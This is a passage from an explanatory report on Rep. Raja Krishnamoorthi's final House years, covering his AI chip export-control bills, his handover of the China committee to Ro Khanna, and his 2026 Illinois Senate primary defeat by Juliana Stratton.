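In July the administration reversed its three-month-old restriction on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in protest. They argued that officials' description of the restriction as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks contradicted a senior official's sworn testimony, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (2025). They also pointed out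 that the reversal came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump.

On August 22, just after Trump said he was open to selling China a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act. The bill would require both the Commerce Department and a joint resolution of Congress to approve each transaction, with a few exceptions such as humanitarian uses. Because Congress rarely acts quickly, this would come close to a ban. The bill would expire after three years. According to the South Asian Herald's *Reps. Krishnamoorthi and Bera Introduce Bill to Block Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the bill covers any chip with a total processing performance above 2,400, among other thresholds. Total processing performance is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's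 H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 15,832, more than six times the limit.

Nvidia's H200 chip soon became the main dispute. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). On December 18 Krishnamoorthi cosponsored Meeks's RESTRICT Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced American chips to countries of concern. The administration approved H200 exports in January anyway. Nvidia said the sales would support American jobs and go only to vetted commercial customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

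Krishnamoorthi's own bill was still in committee in early 2026, according to LegisTrack's *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, and the RESTRICT Act has not become law. Neither was among the four chip bills lawmakers were pushing in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One of the four, the AI Overwatch Act, would also give Congress more power over exports.

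The Chip Security Act, another of the four, has better prospects. Krishnamoorthi was one of eight members from both parties who introduced it in May 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*. It would require a way to verify where advanced chips are and require companies to tell the government when they detect diversion. One way to check a chip's location would be to send it a coded message from a server in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometers of the server. Beall told the June hearing that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China the year before.

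The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November senators were considering similar requirements as part of the annual defense bill, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, but Congress had not enacted them. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). It would reward people who report smuggling, much as the DeepSeek report had recommended. Krishnamoorthi cosponsored the House version, but the House had not yet acted when the Senate voted.

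### Handing over to Ro Khanna

On January 5, 2026, Krishnamoorthi announced that he would step down as ranking member later that month. In *Krishnamoorthi to Step Down as Ranking Member of House Select Committee* (2026), published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he called himself the first South Asian American to lead a congressional committee as chair or ranking member. He also returned to the worry that had surrounded his appointment, urging Americans to compete with China "without succumbing to fear or prejudice". Moolenaar praised his bipartisan leadership.

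Jeffries chose Ro Khanna of California to succeed Krishnamoorthi, and Khanna took over on January 23. The change also affected policy. Khanna had voted against the TikTok bill, and in February he said he was open to selling China older Nvidia chips once the United States had a lead of two or three years, according to New India Abroad's *Ro Khanna open to Nvidia H200 sales*. Krishnamoorthi gave no reason for his departure in his long statement. The most likely explanation is that he was running for the Senate, with the primary ten weeks away.

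## The 2026 Senate campaign and his last year in the House

Dick Durbin, a senator from Illinois since 1997, announced on April 23, 2025, that he would not run again. Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton entered the race the next day with Governor JB Pritzker's endorsement. Robin Kelly, a Chicago-area congresswoman, followed on May 6 and Krishnamoorthi on May 7. According to news reports, Pritzker and his allies had tried to keep Kelly and Krishnamoorthi out of the race, but Pritzker denied this.

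Krishnamoorthi had prepared for years, traveling to county party fundraisers and official events far outside his district and banking more than $19 million before he announced (Szalinski, Moore and Schweikert, 2026, *Stratton defeats Krishnamoorthi with help from Chicago, downstate voters*). Federal rules let House members move their campaign money into a Senate race, so he could use what he had raised while winning fairly safe re-elections. Stratton could not do the same with money raised for state office.

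He had to give up his House seat to run for the Senate. House terms last two years, so his seat was on the same ballot as Durbin's. Nobody may serve in both chambers, and Illinois requires a candidate who files for two incompatible offices to withdraw from one. Duckworth had faced the same choice in 2016.

In his launch video, which Good Morning America quoted, he promised never to be quiet while "billionaires like Elon Musk and a convicted felon", meaning Trump, denied the dreams of the next generation. His main theme was economic mobility. He told Capitol News Illinois that his family's time on food stamps and in public housing motivated his campaign.

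### A lead that did not grow

Krishnamoorthi began advertising on television in July 2025 and never stopped. More than six months passed before any other campaign or outside group went on the air. Szalinski and colleagues put his advertising spending at more than $27 million, while Roll Call's *Illinois Lt. Gov. Juliana Stratton wins Democratic primary for Durbin's seat* cited an estimate of nearly $29 million from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. The lower figure is probably closer, since his campaign reported spending $28.2 million in total through the end of March.

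The advertisements made him well known and gave him an early lead, but his support then stayed in the mid-to-high 30s, according to Szalinski and colleagues. Democratic polling firms, which often work for candidates, had put him as high as 43% in January. Some polls suggest his support was below the mid-30s. Victory Research had him ahead of Stratton by 32% to 21% in late January and by 32% to 29% in the last days of the campaign. He finished with 32.7%. Victory Research's figures suggest that his support held steady while Stratton won over people who had been undecided or had preferred someone else.

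Stratton's rise began in January 2026, when Illinois Future PAC started advertising for her. It was a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on a race but may not give to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so Pritzker, a billionaire who had paid for his own campaigns, could not fund Stratton's the same way. Instead, he gave the super PAC $5 million late in 2025, according to *Illinois Lt. Gov. Juliana Stratton wins Democratic primary for U.S. Senate* (Tareen, 2026).

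She started 2026 with about $1 million on hand, against more than $15 million for Krishnamoorthi, and her campaign spent only about $1.1 million on advertisements. Illinois Future PAC spent at least $12.2 million supporting her and opposing him, less than half of what he spent. The PAC's money also bought less airtime per dollar than his in the final weeks, because television stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the 45 days before a primary but can charge super PACs more.

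### The Palantir donations

In January, Krishnamoorthi also faced criticism for accepting more than $90,000 from donors with ties to President Trump. Nearly $30,000 of it came from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which had a $30 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to help track people for deportation. Sankar's total is well above what one person may give a candidate in a single election cycle, so he must have given it over several cycles or to more than one committee.

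The timing was bad for Krishnamoorthi because federal agents had been carrying out an immigration crackdown in the Chicago area, Operation Midway Blitz, and Stratton wanted to abolish ICE. She attacked him in the debates for the donations and for his past votes to fund the agency.

Krishnamoorthi replied that he had given a sum equal to Sankar's contributions to immigrant rights groups, and he called for dismantling ICE. The donation dealt with the most embarrassing donor but covered only about a third of the disputed $90,000. That $90,000 was less than 0.3 percent of the $31.4 million his campaign raised, so it is hard to believe that he depended on it. His votes were a better subject for criticism, because he would also vote on ICE's budget as a senator. The Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, which supported Stratton, had also taken money from an ICE contractor, CoreCivic. Stratton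 herself had sworn off donations from corporate political action committees, but not from individual billionaires.

### Cryptocurrency, AI and China

As Stratton gained in the polls, two super PACs tied to the cryptocurrency industry spent $10.3 million against her, apparently to help Krishnamoorthi, according to Roll Call. Szalinski and colleagues reported that the groups also promoted Kelly, which led to accusations that they wanted to split the Black vote between her and Stratton, both Black women.

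Such a strategy could have worked. In a late February poll of 546 voters by the Democratic firm Public Policy Polling, Krishnamoorthi led Stratton by 29% to 27% with Kelly included, but trailed by 37% to 32% without her. Most of Kelly's supporters seem to have preferred Stratton as their second choice, though the sample and both gaps were small. Stratton won with Kelly still in the race.

The AI industry does not appear to have played a similar part. Tareen mentioned it among the interests at issue in the Illinois primaries as a whole, but neither her article nor Roll Call's breakdown of the Senate spending identifies an AI industry group that spent money on this race. The dispute over Palantir, which sells data and AI software, was about deportations, not AI regulation.

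Krishnamoorthi's work on AI and chips made little visible difference either. He campaigned on his foreign policy and intelligence experience, but the candidates barely disagreed on policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super PACs Swarm Illinois Democratic Primary* (2026). The TikTok law is the one clear link between the race and China. *Did Krishnamoorthi Lose Huge Lead to Identity*, a commentary published after the vote, counted the law as a liability because the forced sale had arguably put the app in the hands of Trump's supporters. That is a fair complaint about the sale's outcome, but there is no evidence that it moved many votes.

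### The result and the explanations

About 1.26 million people voted in the Democratic primary on March 17, 2026. These are the certified results for the three leading candidates; seven others shared the remaining 8.6%.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Juliana Stratton | 507,689 | 40.4% |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | 411,150 | 32.7% |
| Robin Kelly | 229,788 | 18.3% |

Krishnamoorthi lost the race mainly in Chicago. On the election-night count, Stratton had about 44% there, Kelly 25% and Krishnamoorthi 23%. He and Stratton ran about even in the Cook County suburbs. He carried the nearby suburban counties of DuPage, Lake and Kane, but Stratton won Will County. Statewide, he won 53 counties to her 47, and his best result was 59% in rural Mercer County. But she led in most of the larger population centers outside the Chicago area, including Springfield, Champaign-Urbana and the Illinois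 suburbs of St. Louis.

He conceded shortly after 9:30 that evening, before the Associated Press had called the race, and said that "unlike Donald Trump" he would not question the outcome. He thanked his donors for letting him compete against "very wealthy interests", an obvious reference to Pritzker, and his supporters for defying the party establishment. He also called himself the guy "nobody sent", a play on an old line about Chicago's political machine in which a ward boss turns away a young volunteer by saying "We don't want nobody nobody sent".

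This explanation has considerable merit. Stratton could hardly have advertised without Pritzker's super PAC, and she also had the support of Duckworth and the leaders of both chambers of the state legislature. But Krishnamoorthi was not much of an outsider. About 30 members of Congress endorsed him, as did Bill Daley, whose father and brother had been mayors of Chicago and whose family had run the machine. Krishnamoorthi's own advertisements, the cryptocurrency groups' attacks on Stratton and more than $1 million from the Indian American Impact Fund also came to almost $40 million, roughly three times what Stratton and Illinois Future PAC spent. Pritzker's money probably made Stratton a serious candidate, but it does not explain why so many voters chose someone else after watching Krishnamoorthi's advertisements for eight months.

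*Did Krishnamoorthi Lose Huge Lead to Identity* offers another explanation, that Democrats wanted someone who would put fighting Trump first. Krishnamoorthi stressed his experience and confidence as a legislator, while Stratton ran a profane anti-Trump message and said she would not vote to keep Chuck Schumer as the party's Senate leader. Her approach suited a year in which many Democrats thought their leaders too timid, and it made his ten years in Congress a weakness. This explanation also fits the polls, since he was already well known and undecided voters had had plenty of time to choose him.

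The same commentary discussed whether he lost because of his identity. India West reported that many Indian Americans felt the loss keenly because he seemed to have "done everything right" and could have become the second Indian American senator, after Kamala Harris. The Chicago result is consistent with many Black voters preferring one of the two Black candidates, but they also had political reasons to do so. Krishnamoorthi won dozens of rural counties, so it is difficult to argue that his name or background ruined his chances across the state. Some voters had other concerns. One Stratton supporter told Tareen that she wanted a candidate without money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, which had endorsed both Krishnamoorthi and Kelly.

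### Committee work after the primary

Krishnamoorthi still had more than nine months left in the House. On May 14 he became ranking member of the Intelligence Committee's National Intelligence Enterprise Subcommittee. It oversees the FBI's intelligence operations, the intelligence offices of the State and Treasury departments, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Named Ranking Member of House Intelligence Subcommittee on National Intelligence Enterprise* (2026). He promised to oversee the Trump administration rigorously and protect civil liberties. The Intelligence Committee works mostly in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell what he has done in the post.

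At a China committee hearing on July 15 about protecting federally funded research from theft, Krishnamoorthi turned the discussion to the administration's cuts to that research. Rebecca Keiser of the National Science Foundation agreed that China was trying to recruit American researchers. "But if there's no research left to steal, what's the point?" he asked, according to House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). He had made much the same argument at the June 2025 hearing on AI.

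He was less visible on AI itself. When the committee examined China's efforts to obtain advanced American AI on April 16, House Select Committee Democrats listed five Democrats as questioning witnesses, and he was not among them. By then Ro Khanna had succeeded him as ranking member and was setting the Democrats' direction. Khanna had favored engagement with Beijing even when most of Congress was skeptical, and had visited China in September 2025, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026).

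On September 23, Khanna convened a virtual hearing on a possible agreement between the United States and China to pace AI development and address shared dangers such as loss of human control, according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. The idea went well beyond the narrow dialogue that Mark Beall had suggested to the committee in 2025. Khanna then wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI about their safeguards and asked the director of national intelligence for two formal assessments of the threat from increasingly powerful AI, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

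There is no sign that Krishnamoorthi took part in any of this. The subject would have suited him, as he had called for AI to be safe before its release and his new subcommittee oversees the director's office. He remained active on the House Select Committee on the CCP in other ways, and its Democrats listed him alongside Khanna as late as November 18.

### The November elections and his plans

In August, Krishnamoorthi's political action committee, Equal Opportunity Now (registered as Reviving American Jobs Again PAC, or RAJA PAC), said it would give $100,000 to Democratic candidates and groups in Illinois and elsewhere. "My name may not be on the ballot. But I'm still all in," he wrote in a fundraising message quoted in IANS's *Raja Krishnamoorthi PAC puts $100,000 into races* (2026). Such a committee can usually give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so the money could fund about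 20 maximum contributions. The money is useful to a new candidate but small next to the $3.2 million his Senate campaign still had at the end of March.

Stratton won the Senate seat on November 3 with 62% of the vote against Don Tracy, a former chair of the state Republican Party. News organizations called the race as soon as the polls closed (Dougherty and Malevska, 2026, *Stratton coasts to victory to become Illinois' newest U.S. senator*). Krishnamoorthi's House seat went to Melissa Bean, a moderate Democrat who had held it from 2005 to 2011. She had won an eight-way primary in March with about 32% of the vote, and she claimed victory over the Republican Jennifer Davis on election night (Peterson and McCoppin, 2026, *Bean claims victory in bid to return to Congress and succeed Krishnamoorthi*).

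Democrats also won control of both chambers of Congress, as *After the Blue Wave* (Ebony Only, 2026) noted the next day. Krishnamoorthi therefore seems to have given up more by running for the Senate. Had he stayed in the House, he would have had a good chance of chairing a subcommittee again, and perhaps the China committee, if the new House renews it.

His term ends on January 3, 2027. He talked to Pyke in October about the defeat and his next steps, but he does not appear to have announced a new job or another candidacy. His clearest commitment is still his August promise to stay active in politics and help elect other Democrats. On November 24, NPR's Steve Inskeep interviewed him about how the new Democratic majority would view Trump's involvement in business and the stock market (*Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, D-Ill., on Trump's involvement in the stock market*), though he will not be in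 Congress for any inquiries that follow.
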